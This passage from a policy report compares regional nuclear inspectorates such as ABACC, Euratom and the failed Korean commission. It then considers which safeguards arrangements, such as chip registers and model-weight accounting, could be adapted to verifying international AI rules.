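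Finally, Brazil considers the combination of ABACC and IAEA inspections robust. In 2004 a Brazilian diplomat told the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* that an open democracy with a strong record of compliance did not need the Protocol's extra measures. But Brazil's military secretly sought nuclear weapons under an earlier government, as former president José Sarney confirmed in 2005. The Protocol is meant to detect that kind of programme, and a future government might be less trustworthy than the present one.

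### What ABACC cannot supply

ABACC's secretary told a meeting in April 2025 that ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced (Marzo, 2025). Nearly all of this work goes into checking what Brazil and Argentina have declared. In a 2026 statement, Brazil claimed only that the IAEA had consistently found no diversion of "declared nuclear material".

| What inspectors want to know | Brazil's existing agreements | What the Protocol would add |
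|---|---|---|
| Is the declared uranium still there? | Regular inspections by ABACC and the IAEA | Little |
| Is a declared plant working as declared? | Design checks, unannounced inspections and surface samples | Short-notice access to other buildings on the site |
| Is a workshop making centrifuges for a second plant? | No routine reports or visits if it has no nuclear material | A declaration of the work and a right to follow it up |
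| Could a mine supply undeclared feed? | No full accounts until the uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment | The location, status and capacity of each mine |

ABACC and the IAEA can each call a "special inspection", which may include access to additional places, but only if they think the information they have is inadequate. Requesting one amounts to an accusation. Visits under the Protocol are routine, so the IAEA can go to a workshop without implying that the government has done anything wrong.

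Doubling its visits to Resende would not make ABACC more likely to find an undeclared plant elsewhere. ABACC's *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026) presents the Protocol as the IAEA's way to rule out undeclared material and activities.

ABACC's Argentine engineers may hear rumours about Brazilian projects or notice that a supplier has an unexplained customer. The Protocol would not provide this informal knowledge, which could be valuable, but nobody can verify how much Argentina knows.

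### Argentina's position and Brazil's new regulator

Argentina has not accepted the Protocol either, though its reasons seem different. In a dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy, Costa finds that in the 2000s Brazil wanted technological independence and international status, while Argentina wanted access to export markets. An exporter has more to gain from reassuring other countries. According to *Armas nucleares, fuente de tensión geopolítica*, a 2025 opinion article in La Nación, Argentina has indicated that it intends to join once Brazil is able to.

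Argentina's recent diplomacy does not suggest that it will accept the Protocol before Brazil does. On 12 May 2026, Argentina (2026) asked the review conference to add "voluntary" to a paragraph about the Protocol and to delete "as soon as possible" from a passage encouraging all states to bring a Protocol into force. Waiting for Brazil avoids a quarrel inside ABACC, but it gives Brazil an effective veto over what Argentina lets the IAEA see.

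A new regulator, the Autoridade Nacional de Segurança Nuclear (ANSN), has taken over nuclear regulation in Brazil from the National Nuclear Energy Commission, which also runs research institutes. During the Resende dispute, the commission's president publicly defended the limits on access while the commission was responsible for the plant's last outstanding licence. A separate regulator should reduce such conflicts of interest.

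The ANSN recently completed its first year of operation. In September 2026 it signed agreements with the American and Russian regulators, as Petronotícias' *ANSN assina acordos com EUA e Rússia para ampliar cooperação* reports. The American agreement covers safeguards and inspector training but excludes information about technologies that could help make weapons. The agreement may strengthen Brazil's national accounting system, but it does not change Brazil's policy on the Protocol, because the government decides which treaties to join.

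### The suppliers' exception

Countries that export nuclear technology also had to decide whether ABACC was an adequate substitute for the Protocol. In the 2000s, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules for such exports, disagreed about who should be allowed to buy enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed selling it only to countries that already had working plants, but the group could not agree on this.

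In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a rule that requires a buyer to have an Additional Protocol or, until it has one, to take part in a regional accounting arrangement that the IAEA's Board has approved. This exception was clearly meant for Brazil and Argentina. Both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so the other members could not have adopted a stricter rule without them.

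According to NTI, the decision recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as "an alternative to the Additional Protocol". The rule can also be read more narrowly, as a temporary allowance for countries expected to join the Protocol later. But it sets no deadline, so in practice the allowance can last indefinitely.

*The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes Brazil and Argentina as working under "a strict model of safeguards inspections", and the quality of ABACC's inspections is not really the issue. A company that sells a centrifuge plant needs to know that the buyer will not copy the machines and install them somewhere secret. ABACC can account for the uranium in the plant the company sold, but that does not rule out copies elsewhere.

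The exception is weak as a judgement about verification, though it makes some sense as a political compromise. A rule that excluded Brazil and Argentina might have driven them out of the group or blocked any agreement, and the other conditions on sales still apply.

### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine that would carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this, but ordinary inspections do not suit a submarine because inspectors cannot check the fuel at sea, and the navy does not want outsiders to learn how the reactor works or where the vessel has been.

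The IAEA's model agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement requires "special procedures" instead. The state must confirm that the use does not conflict with its earlier promises and that nobody will make explosives from the material while the procedures apply. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil gave both assurances when it asked for talks in December 2021.

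A submarine core containing 800 kg of uranium enriched to 19% would hold 152 kg of uranium-235, or about two significant quantities. Inspectors could verify the uranium before a factory makes it into fuel and again when the navy removes the core, perhaps ten years later. Fuel manufacture and loading are probably the hardest stages to check, since the navy may want to conceal the fuel's shape and composition. Seals on containers and on the reactor could help show that the uranium stayed in place, if the navy allowed inspectors close enough to check them.

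Low enrichment makes the fuel much less useful for a bomb, but "low-enriched" covers everything below 20%. By the earlier formula, turning 19% uranium into one significant quantity of 90% uranium takes only about 290 separative work units if the tails are at 4%, compared with 5,800 when starting from natural uranium. It would use only about 159 kg of the core's uranium. Brazil has the enrichment plants to do this, so the IAEA needs good evidence that the fuel is still in the submarine.

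ABACC's representatives attend the negotiations, and its inspectors, like the IAEA's, check the land-based prototype reactor that Brazil is building. ABACC also passes documents between Brazil and the IAEA. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023) records that the IAEA wrote to ABACC on 9 May 2023 to remind Brazil that it owed early design information, and that a preliminary version arrived through ABACC 16 days later. However, ABACC's involvement may make secrets harder to protect, because the inspectors it sends to Brazilian plants come from Argentina's nuclear industry.

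The IAEA first proposed safeguards measures in November 2022. By November 2024 it had received updated design information on the prototype and tested a way of inspecting it without revealing sensitive details. It had also asked France, which is helping Brazil with the submarine, for any information France had to report under its own Additional Protocol. France replied that it was working on the conventional components. The IAEA could therefore use another country's Protocol to learn about Brazil's programme, but only about what that country supplied.

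There is still time to agree on the procedures. In 2009 Brazil hoped to have the submarine in service by 2021, but Naval News' *Brazil's nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group* reports that delivery is now due in 2034 or later. In May 2026 Brazil said it had consulted ABACC and the IAEA regularly since 2022, but it did not announce an agreement.

Once the arrangement is ready, the Director General will send it to the Board of Governors for "appropriate action", a phrase that does not make clear whether the Board must approve it. If Brazil obtains a long period without checks on the fuel, Australia and South Korea could ask for the same. Australia is negotiating its own naval arrangement with the IAEA, and InDepthNews notes that President Trump announced plans for South Korean nuclear submarines in October 2025. Neither country has an equivalent of ABACC to send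 inspectors from a neighbouring country.

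## Why have other regions not built their own inspectorates?

Europe and South America are still the only regions with an inspectorate between the national authorities and the IAEA. North and South Korea came closest to creating a third. In December 1991, the month ABACC's founding agreement took effect, they agreed to inspect each other. Their negotiators met 13 times in ten months, but no inspection took place. Other regions have only complaint procedures, training networks or proposals that no government took up.

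### The Joint Declaration

For decades North Korea had demanded that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from the South. By 1991 South Korea was demanding inspections at Yongbyon, the North's nuclear complex, where it suspected the North of building a plant to separate plutonium.

Both demands suddenly looked achievable. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced plans to eliminate many American tactical nuclear weapons. In November, South Korea's president, Roh Tae-woo, gave up any right to enrichment and reprocessing plants, and on 18 December he said that no nuclear weapons remained in his country. Eight days later the North dropped its own draft treaty and proposed one that copied much of the South's. In *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective*, written in the mid-1990s, Cheon (2015) thinks the North needed better relations with the United States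 and Japan, which both insisted on inspection first.

North and South Korea agreed on the text of the Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula on 31 December 1991, and it took effect on 19 February 1992. They promised not to make, possess or deploy nuclear weapons and not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. They agreed to give up more than Brazil and Argentina had, since those two kept their enrichment plants.

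Article 4 was the weak point. In the text published by NTI, each side would inspect places "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". The inspecting country could name a site, but the host could refuse it. Morse, writing for the United States Information Agency in April 1992, said the future inspections would include a right to "challenge" suspect plants and bases, but Article 4 gave neither side that right.

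The declaration left the inspection procedures to a South-North Joint Nuclear Control Commission, which first met on 19 March 1992. The two governments had given it about two months to write the rules and planned to start inspections within 20 days after that. Officials from each country would visit the other, without a common accounting system or a permanent staff like ABACC's.

### What each side wanted to inspect

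The two drafts had very little in common.

| | South Korea's proposal | North Korea's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visits | 56 places a year in each country | No equal quota |
| Nuclear sites | Equal numbers on both sides | Yongbyon |
| Military bases | Bases on both sides | All American bases in the South |
| Choice of site | By agreement for regular visits, by the inspecting side alone for special ones | Fixed by the two items above |
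| Timing | Regular visits every quarter, special ones at 24 hours' notice | Both inspections at the same time |
| Right to refuse | None for special visits | Kept |

Accounts of the South's proposal differ slightly, though both give a total of 56. Cheon counts 20 military bases among the 56 places, while NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization* describes 16 regular inspections of nuclear sites and 40 special inspections of bases. With 56 visits in each direction, there would have been 112 a year, the same number of inspections that ABACC carried out in 2024, so the total was not extravagant.

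South Korea argued that each side should open the same kinds of sites, both nuclear plants and military bases. The IAEA had had access to all of the South's nuclear plants since 1975, so the South saw no reason to treat opening them as a new concession. It also objected to opening bases that no outsider had ever inspected if North Korea kept its own closed.

The North wanted each side to remove the other's suspicions at the same time. Its leader, Kim Il-sung, claimed in September 1991 that the South held more than 1,000 American nuclear weapons. When Roh announced that they were gone, the North replied that he had no authority over them and could not vouch for their removal.

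Each side's hardest demand made some technical sense. If the United States had kept a few bombs and could move them among ten bases, inspectors who visited one base at a time might never find them. Visiting all ten at once would prevent this. The South feared that the North had an undeclared plant, which inspectors would not find if the host could veto the site. Twenty-four hours' notice would give the North far too little time to dismantle a reprocessing plant, though it would be enough to fly a bomb elsewhere.

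Ordinary nuclear accounting could not have met the North's demand, because it checks declared material in civil plants and the North was asking about finished weapons that belonged to a third country. The United States was willing to open its bases. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Koreas Move Toward Accord to Bar A-Arms* promised that North Korean inspectors "won't find anything there, because there won't be anything". But neither South Korea nor the United States would open every base in return for access to Yongbyon alone.

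A small trial inspection might have helped. In December 1991 South Korea offered to open Kunsan airbase and one civilian nuclear site to inspection by the end of January, in exchange for inspections of Sunchon airbase and Yongbyon in North Korea. But it required both sides to agree first to scrap reprocessing plants, and the North put off the discussion.

The North also had reason to fear what inspectors might learn at its bases. According to the same newspaper report, American defence leaders had recently discussed with their South Korean counterparts the possible use of force against the North's nuclear plants. An inspector's sketch of a site could be used as a target map. The Americans were just as suspicious. According to the National Security Archive (2017), the Bush administration was constantly aware that the North might negotiate in bad faith or look for loopholes in any inspection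 agreement.

### How the talks collapsed

The talks were in trouble before the commission met. In late February the North asked that the commission take "joint actions against nuclear threats outside the Korean Peninsula", apparently meaning Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Adds New Demand in Koreans' Nuclear Talks* (1992). At the first meeting, according to NTI, the North said the agreements were statements of intent that did not bind it. The early June date for inspections passed with no inspection rules in place.

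Meanwhile the North was letting in IAEA inspectors. It had signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement on 30 January 1992, and the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* describes its first nine months of dealings with the IAEA that year as "intimate cooperation". This weakened the case for a second set of inspectors. At the commission's sixth meeting, in June, the North said the IAEA's visits had removed all suspicion. The South answered that it was more suspicious than ever, partly because of a large building at Yongbyon. The North called the building a "radiochemical laboratory", but the South considered it a reprocessing plant, which the Joint Declaration banned.

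The IAEA's findings soon supported the South. The North had declared that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples from Yongbyon indicated that it had done so more than once, so it was unclear how much plutonium the North had. The IAEA wanted to visit two undeclared sites that it believed were connected with reprocessing waste, but the North said they were military.

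The annual joint American and South Korean exercise, Team Spirit, became the other main obstacle. South Korea had cancelled the 1992 exercise on 7 January that year, just as the North promised to sign its safeguards agreement. By September, South Korea had decided to hold the next one because the commission had made no progress. It then offered to cancel if the two sides adopted inspection rules by the end of November and carried out a first inspection by 20 December, but the North wanted the cancellation first.

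Each government now refused to meet the other's condition. At the commission's 13th and last meeting, on 25 January 1993, the North refused to negotiate about anything until the South called off the exercise, and the South announced that it would go ahead.

In late February the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection of the two sites. According to Bunk, a history website, the agency had never before used this power at an undeclared site. On 12 March the North announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended its withdrawal in June.

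The IAEA made its demand a month after the commission's last meeting, although the demand is sometimes listed among the causes of the commission's failure. The argument over the two sites had probably already made the North more wary. But the commission had failed to agree on a single visit even during the months when the North was cooperating with the IAEA, so its own disagreements seem to have been enough to make it fail.

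The declaration formally remained in force. In February 2000 President Bill Clinton certified to Congress that its implementation was progressing, although nobody had carried out an inspection under it. In October 2002, according to NTI, North Korea admitted to a secret enrichment programme.

This period did produce one useful national institution, the Technology Center for Nuclear Control, which South Korea set up in March 1994 to develop its own inspections, material accounts and measurements. Cheon welcomed it as a way to make the South's nuclear work more transparent, whatever the North did.

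### Could the Koreas have copied ABACC?

At a workshop in the early 2000s, Cheon, in *Applying ABACC Experiences to the Korean Peninsula*, argued that the two Koreas had started in the wrong place. They had tried to agree on intrusive inspections without first building any confidence, while Brazil and Argentina had exchanged visits and information for years. He proposed four stages:

- modest confidence-building measures;
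- reciprocal inspections, limited to nuclear sites;
- a joint agency, KANAC, with common accounts;
- a four-party agreement with the IAEA.

KANAC would have had two powers that ABACC does not have in the same form. It could have started special inspections on its own initiative, which Cheon hoped would make it more independent of the two governments. It would also have controlled all nuclear material that either country produced, imported or exported, and distributed it to operators. To get past the old dispute, Cheon suggested that the IAEA and South Korea visit the two undeclared sites while North Korea visited two American bases.

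Some of the workshop's participants doubted that procedure was the problem. A political scientist argued that ignorance of procedure does not keep states from cooperating, and questioned whether a good procedure would help if North Korea did not want one. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had feared that the other would destroy it, whereas both Koreas had reason to fear this.

Another participant, who had inside knowledge of ABACC, questioned Cheon's order of events. Before inspections can start, the two sides have to declare their material, describe their plants and make preliminary visits, and this work itself builds confidence. The correction is reasonable and fits what happened in South America, where trust and technical preparation grew together. The Korean commission attempted little of this work. It spent most of its time on which sites inspectors could enter and how soon, and never properly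 began exchanging inventories.

ABACC also had a better way to handle problems, because permanent staff from both countries evaluate its inspectors' findings. The two Korean governments could take a dispute only to the commission in which they were already arguing.

### Europe's failed inspectorates

Even Europe did not always succeed in building regional inspectorates. Ozga describes two other European bodies with inspection powers from the same decade as Euratom, and an earlier plan that would have gone further than either.

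The European Defence Community, a plan for a joint European army, would have required each member to get permission to produce more than 500 g of fissile material a year. France rejected the treaty in 1954, which ended the plan. The French government wanted to limit West Germany without accepting the same limits itself.

The Western European Union, a defence pact, created an Armaments Control Agency to verify members' weapons. On paper the agency could send multinational teams to factories and stores, but members never ratified the legal instruments for inspection without consent and denied it the money to hire nuclear specialists, so it had to accept governments' own inventories. Britain was exempt from the nuclear controls, and France refused to let anyone inspect its nuclear programme.

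The European Nuclear Energy Agency had a narrower task. From 1959 it had the power to inspect joint projects, such as a reprocessing plant, and material it had supplied. Its rules for punishing offenders were fairly strict. Two-thirds of its steering committee could vote to stop aid to a member, and the accused member's vote did not count. Sweden and Italy, which were both considering nuclear weapons at the time, had tried to require a unanimous vote that included the accused member. The agency survives as a research and policy body, but Euratom and the IAEA took over its inspections.

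Euratom lasted because it had direct legal powers, a paid staff and members who wanted American reactors and fuel.

### The Middle East

In 1988 the IAEA's General Conference asked for a study of how safeguards could work in the Middle East. The resulting study, *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (IAEA, 1989), covered 16 states from Libya to Iran and found "no common pattern" on which to base a regional agreement.

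| Status in 1989 | States |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement in force | 6 |
| In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no agreement yet | 6 |
| Treaty signed but not ratified | 1 |
| Agreement covering only listed items (Israel) | 1 |
| Neither treaty nor agreement | 2 |

The study described Euratom at some length, but none of its six options was a regional inspectorate. Four would extend IAEA agreements to more states and plants. The fifth would have every state make the same binding declaration, and the sixth would create a nuclear-weapon-free zone where the IAEA would still carry out routine inspections.

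The workload would hardly have justified a separate inspectorate. The region had six reactors under safeguards, all for research. At the model agreement's maximum of 50 person-days of inspection a year for each reactor, they would have needed 300 person-days a year, or fewer than two full-time inspectors.

Inspectors could not enter the difficult sites. Israel accepted IAEA inspection of one research reactor but not of the larger one at Dimona. Iraq was one of the six states with a comprehensive agreement, but within two years inspectors had discovered that it was secretly trying to make a bomb. Giving all 16 states the same agreement would have made the system fairer, but would not by itself have exposed Iraq's program.

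The study also described how two existing zones handle complaints. Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, a member could ask the treaty's council for a special inspection of another member. A suspected state could also request an inspection of itself to clear its name. The South Pacific's Treaty of Rarotonga provides for special inspectors who report to a committee of members. These arrangements cost little because inspections happen only after a request, but they provide no regular check. In 1992 Tlatelolco's members amended their treaty to leave special inspections to the IAEA.

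A regional inspectorate would appeal to countries that do not trust the IAEA's judgement. A participant in the Korean workshop who had helped run seminars on ABACC in the Middle East said that Israel had shown the most interest. Its officials would not believe an IAEA finding that Iran had no nuclear weapons unless Israelis had taken part in the inspections. The officials also said they wanted to see democracies in the Arab states first, which the participant thought might take 50 years. Israel would have to reciprocate by letting Arab or Iranian inspectors into Dimona, which would be just as hard to accept.

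Later efforts have not produced an inspectorate either. A United Nations conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction has met regularly since 2019, but Israel has not attended. In 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a consortium in which Iran would share uranium enrichment with other countries in the region. Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June, before the negotiators had agreed on anything.

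A consortium could help an inspectorate, because foreign engineers who work in a plant every day may notice a new pipe or a missing cylinder before an inspector does. European planners liked joint plants for this reason in 1956, and Britain considered joint enrichment plants the best hope of "real security". But Ozga points out that partners also gain experience they could later use in a plant of their own.

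### Asia and Africa

In the 1990s, Japanese and American specialists proposed nuclear communities for Asia. "Asiatom" took its name and general idea from Euratom, while "Pacatom" would have included Pacific countries such as the United States. The proposals dealt mostly with fuel supply, spent fuel, reactor safety and openness about plutonium, though some included regional safeguards. They were discussed at conferences, but governments never negotiated a treaty to create either body.

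Politics was probably the main obstacle. Cheon wrote in the mid-1990s that the states of north-east Asia had "virtually nil" security cooperation and no regional forum for it. China had nuclear weapons, Japan was separating plutonium, and South Korea had promised not to do so. Euratom had coped with a similar inequality between France and West Germany, but those two countries were becoming allies. Japan also had little to gain, because its 1977 agreement already promised treatment as favourable as Euratom's, based on its national system alone.

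Africa has a regional nuclear body, but the IAEA carries out routine verification. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which bans nuclear weapons on the continent, took effect in 2009 and established the African Commission on Nuclear Energy. The commission collects members' reports, promotes peaceful nuclear work and handles complaints. If it considers a complaint serious enough, it can ask the IAEA to inspect and send representatives along. A permanent African inspectorate would have few large plants to visit, since only South Africa has a working nuclear power station.

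The Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network, founded in 2009, and ASEANTOM, a network of South-East Asian nuclear regulators, have no inspection powers. Their members meet, compare methods and organise training. This probably suits them better than an inspectorate would, because an authority with two safeguards officials cannot spare one to inspect neighbouring countries. It can still benefit from a neighbour's help in learning how to fill in an inventory report.

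### Five conditions

The successes and the Korean failure suggest some conditions that a regional inspectorate might need.

| Condition | Europe, 1958 | Brazil and Argentina, 1991 | The Koreas, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable nuclear programmes | No | Yes | No |
| Political settlement first | Yes | Largely | On paper |
| Acceptance of reciprocal access | Yes, except for defence sites | Yes | No |
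| Money | Yes | Yes, for a small agency | Never tested |
| Added value over the IAEA | Yes | Yes | For the South, but little for the North |

Similar nuclear programmes help states set up a joint inspectorate but do not seem essential. Luxembourg, which had almost no nuclear industry, joined Euratom alongside France, which was preparing to build a bomb. The Korean case was harder because the most important weapons belonged to the United States. Seoul could open its own plants to inspectors but needed Washington to open the American bases.

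A political settlement looks more important, since the members of both successful bodies had reached one, while the two Koreas were still technically at war. But a settlement is not enough. The members of the Western European Union were allies, yet they gave their inspection agency neither access nor money.

Reciprocal access fits the cases best, but it is a nearly circular explanation, since inspection depends on governments letting inspectors in. A more useful question is why a reluctant government would agree. Euratom's members wanted American fuel. Brazil and Argentina wanted to reassure foreign suppliers without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a joint system let them do so. North Korea could hope to improve relations with the United States and Japan by admitting the IAEA, so it had little to gain from admitting South Korean inspectors beyond the chance to visit American bases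 in South Korea.

South Korea had more to gain from a joint system. Cheon argued that Korean inspectors could visit uranium mines and refineries, which the IAEA did not inspect, and enter control rooms and neighbouring buildings. They would also speak the operators' language and might notice things that a foreigner would miss. But he accepted that people would doubt the value of these inspections unless they were stricter than the IAEA's, and North Korea refused stricter inspections.

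Three cases cannot show which condition matters most. They do suggest that a proposal should begin with what its least willing member would gain.

### Extra cost, or cover for a state?

A new regional body would not necessarily save the IAEA any work. The IAEA has to reach its own conclusions, so it would still take measurements, and plants would have to admit one more inspectorate. Euratom and the IAEA spent years watching each other work before they found a way to reduce this duplication. In a region with only a few research reactors, the savings would be unlikely to cover the cost of a headquarters.

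Another objection is that a regional body could help its members keep outsiders away. Euratom's early dealings with the United States give this some support. Under their 1958 agreement, each side had a right to check that the other's controls worked. According to Ozga, Euratom would discuss its techniques at headquarters but did not let American officials see records or inspection reports, or compare the material in a plant with the accounts. By 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge how effective Euratom's safeguards were. Nothing suggests that Euratom was hiding a diversion, but a group of states with something to hide could have used Euratom's arguments about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

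Critics of a Korean ABACC raised a similar worry, that the joint agency would become the main inspector and the IAEA would only supplement it. In response, Cheon proposed making the joint agency explicitly supplementary. He also wanted North Korea to resolve suspicions about its past before the IAEA joined the system. That would have kept the IAEA from making an incomplete declaration look credible, but the North would have had to settle its most difficult dispute before it received the main benefit.

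## Which of these arrangements could carry over to verifying AI?

No treaty limits the development of AI, and no international agency inspects it. A typical rule in a future treaty might forbid companies to train an AI model above a certain size without safety tests. Several researchers have proposed ways for governments to verify compliance with such a treaty, and most of them use the IAEA or arms control as a starting point.

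To train a large model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers, called "weights", that determines how the model behaves. Inspectors could try to check the chips, the computation or the finished model.

### What researchers have proposed

In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker concluded that verifying AI rules could become about as manageable as verifying past arms treaties, but only if governments first develop ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and build a partial inspection system that they could expand later.

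*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. It rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping data as highly feasible, because building one requires nobody's consent. Voluntary reporting by developers rates in the middle. Confidential inventories of the hardware in each data centre rate low, because no central body exists that could demand them.

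That last rating seems too pessimistic. In Krawec's scheme, companies report directly to an international body, but in nuclear safeguards, operators report to a national authority first. A government could require the inventories now and decide later whether to share them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that national regulators do much more. They would assess the risks of large training runs in advance, audit data centres and decide whether a company may release a model. An international agency would set common standards, monitor compliance and eventually send inspectors. Countries that did not comply could not import the best chips.

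In their July 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish direct verification from indirect verification, in which a national regulator stands between the inspectors and the companies. They do not choose between the two, but they expect the inspecting country to prefer direct verification because it gives better information, and the inspected country to prefer indirect verification to protect its secrets.

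In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed a new inspectorate in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which compares 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, but almost half of the mechanisms in treaties with more parties use an institution's inspectors. The proposed body would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a state that has a powerful ally.

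| Proposal | Work for national bodies | Work for an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Krawec, hardware inventories | None specified | Collects them from companies |
| Belfield | Regulate training runs, data centres and releases | Sets standards, monitors and later inspects |
| Harack and colleagues, indirect option | Check companies | Checks whether national rules meet the standard |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Supply data and request inspections | Monitors continuously and inspects |

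### Who oversees AI in late 2026

The European Commission probably has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to withdraw them. It can also impose fines, which are not among Euratom's sanctions. But the act excludes military and national security uses and does not require anyone to account for chips.

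The US government relies mainly on voluntary testing before release, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine summarising a report in *The Information*. Some states have gone further, including Illinois with its audit law, SB 315. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but the same report says they have not agreed on key points. Developers also invite outside evaluators and auditors, who depend on the developers for access.

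National AI safety or security institutes test models too. In 2024 Belfield counted ten countries and the EU in their international network.

None of these bodies reports to an international verifier. If the Commission and an American auditor reached different conclusions about the same model, nobody would have the job of finding out why. IAEA staff routinely investigate when an exporter's report does not match an importer's.

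### A national register of chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Belfield suggests a register that could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a unique number, and companies would report every transfer. If a chip disappeared, its last registered holder would be responsible for it. Auditors would visit randomly chosen sites to check the register.

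A data centre that begins the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and sends 5,000 for destruction should end with 115,000. Any other number means a mistake or a loss, because chips, unlike plutonium powder, do not get stuck in pipes. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to check 265 chips for a 90% chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing, or 2,618 if only 100 were missing. If nobody could forge the chips' serial numbers, an operator could not fill the gaps with chips from another site.

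Someone would also have to verify repairs and disposals. Harack and colleagues warn that operators often need to replace faulty chips, and that an inspector might have to watch each replacement to make sure nobody tampers with the equipment.

The United States may soon create part of a register to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. By early December 2026 the act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

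The version that a House committee passed in March covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, whereas a nuclear accounting system starts with the material inside a country's own borders. An American register limited to exports would leave out the domestic data centres that other countries would most want to know about.

To check a chip's location, a computer at a known place sends it a coded question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. (Belfield says that a chip diverted from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer to respond. Over 7,000 km, the round trip would actually add at least 47 milliseconds, which makes the move much easier to detect.)

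The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told a congressman the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology, which suggests that feasibility is not the main problem.

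Inspections would still need to be hard to predict. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which might give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive. IAEA inspectors in Japan visit at random to avoid the same problem.

The hardest part of building a chip register is making it complete. Companies have already sold a great many chips, and the American export control bureau is so short of resources that it has found smuggling almost impossible to stop, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. China could also leave chips made at home out of its register. Unregistered chips become a little less of a problem over time because newer chips soon outperform them, whereas plutonium that a state hid in 1990 would still work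 in a bomb.

Small data centres might also have to register if developers can train a large model across many sites with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume they will be able to. In Japan, about three-quarters of nuclear accounting reports come from very small users, which suggests that registering small data centres could create a lot of paperwork.

### What a chip count cannot show

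Chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium. Belfield compares them to uranium because both are scarce inputs that governments can control, but training does not use up a chip, and the same chip, like a centrifuge, can make a permitted product one month and a forbidden one the next. An operator could use all 115,000 chips for an undeclared training run without removing any from their racks.

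The renter may also be in another country. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of buying chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A register would show where those chips are and who owns them, but not who is using them.

Accounting for the models themselves is harder still, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original behind. If a company begins and ends the year with one model, the nuclear formula gives:

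unaccounted for = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

An inventory of model weights would still balance after someone copied them, because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He gives no proof, but an inventory could not rule it out. Access logs and good computer security would be more useful than material accounting.

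There is also no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, but the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks above 10²⁵. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, or 16,000 running for 180. If better methods cut the computation needed for an equally capable model to a tenth, 3,200 chips could train it in 90 days. The number of chips that matters could therefore change within a year, unlike the eight kilograms of plutonium that make up a significant quantity.

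OpenAI has suggested measuring capability more directly. UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI* reports that the company wants developers to agree on common measures, including how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI would set the first limit at the point where developers can no longer reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Prediction accuracy can be given as a number, but two companies' scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and method. Deciding whether a developer can "reliably monitor" a model requires judgement, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

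### Relying on a good national regulator

An international AI agency could inspect more lightly in countries whose regulator is independent of developers, reports promptly and produces findings that agree with the agency's own. The IAEA offered lighter inspections in the 1970s to states with level II assurance.

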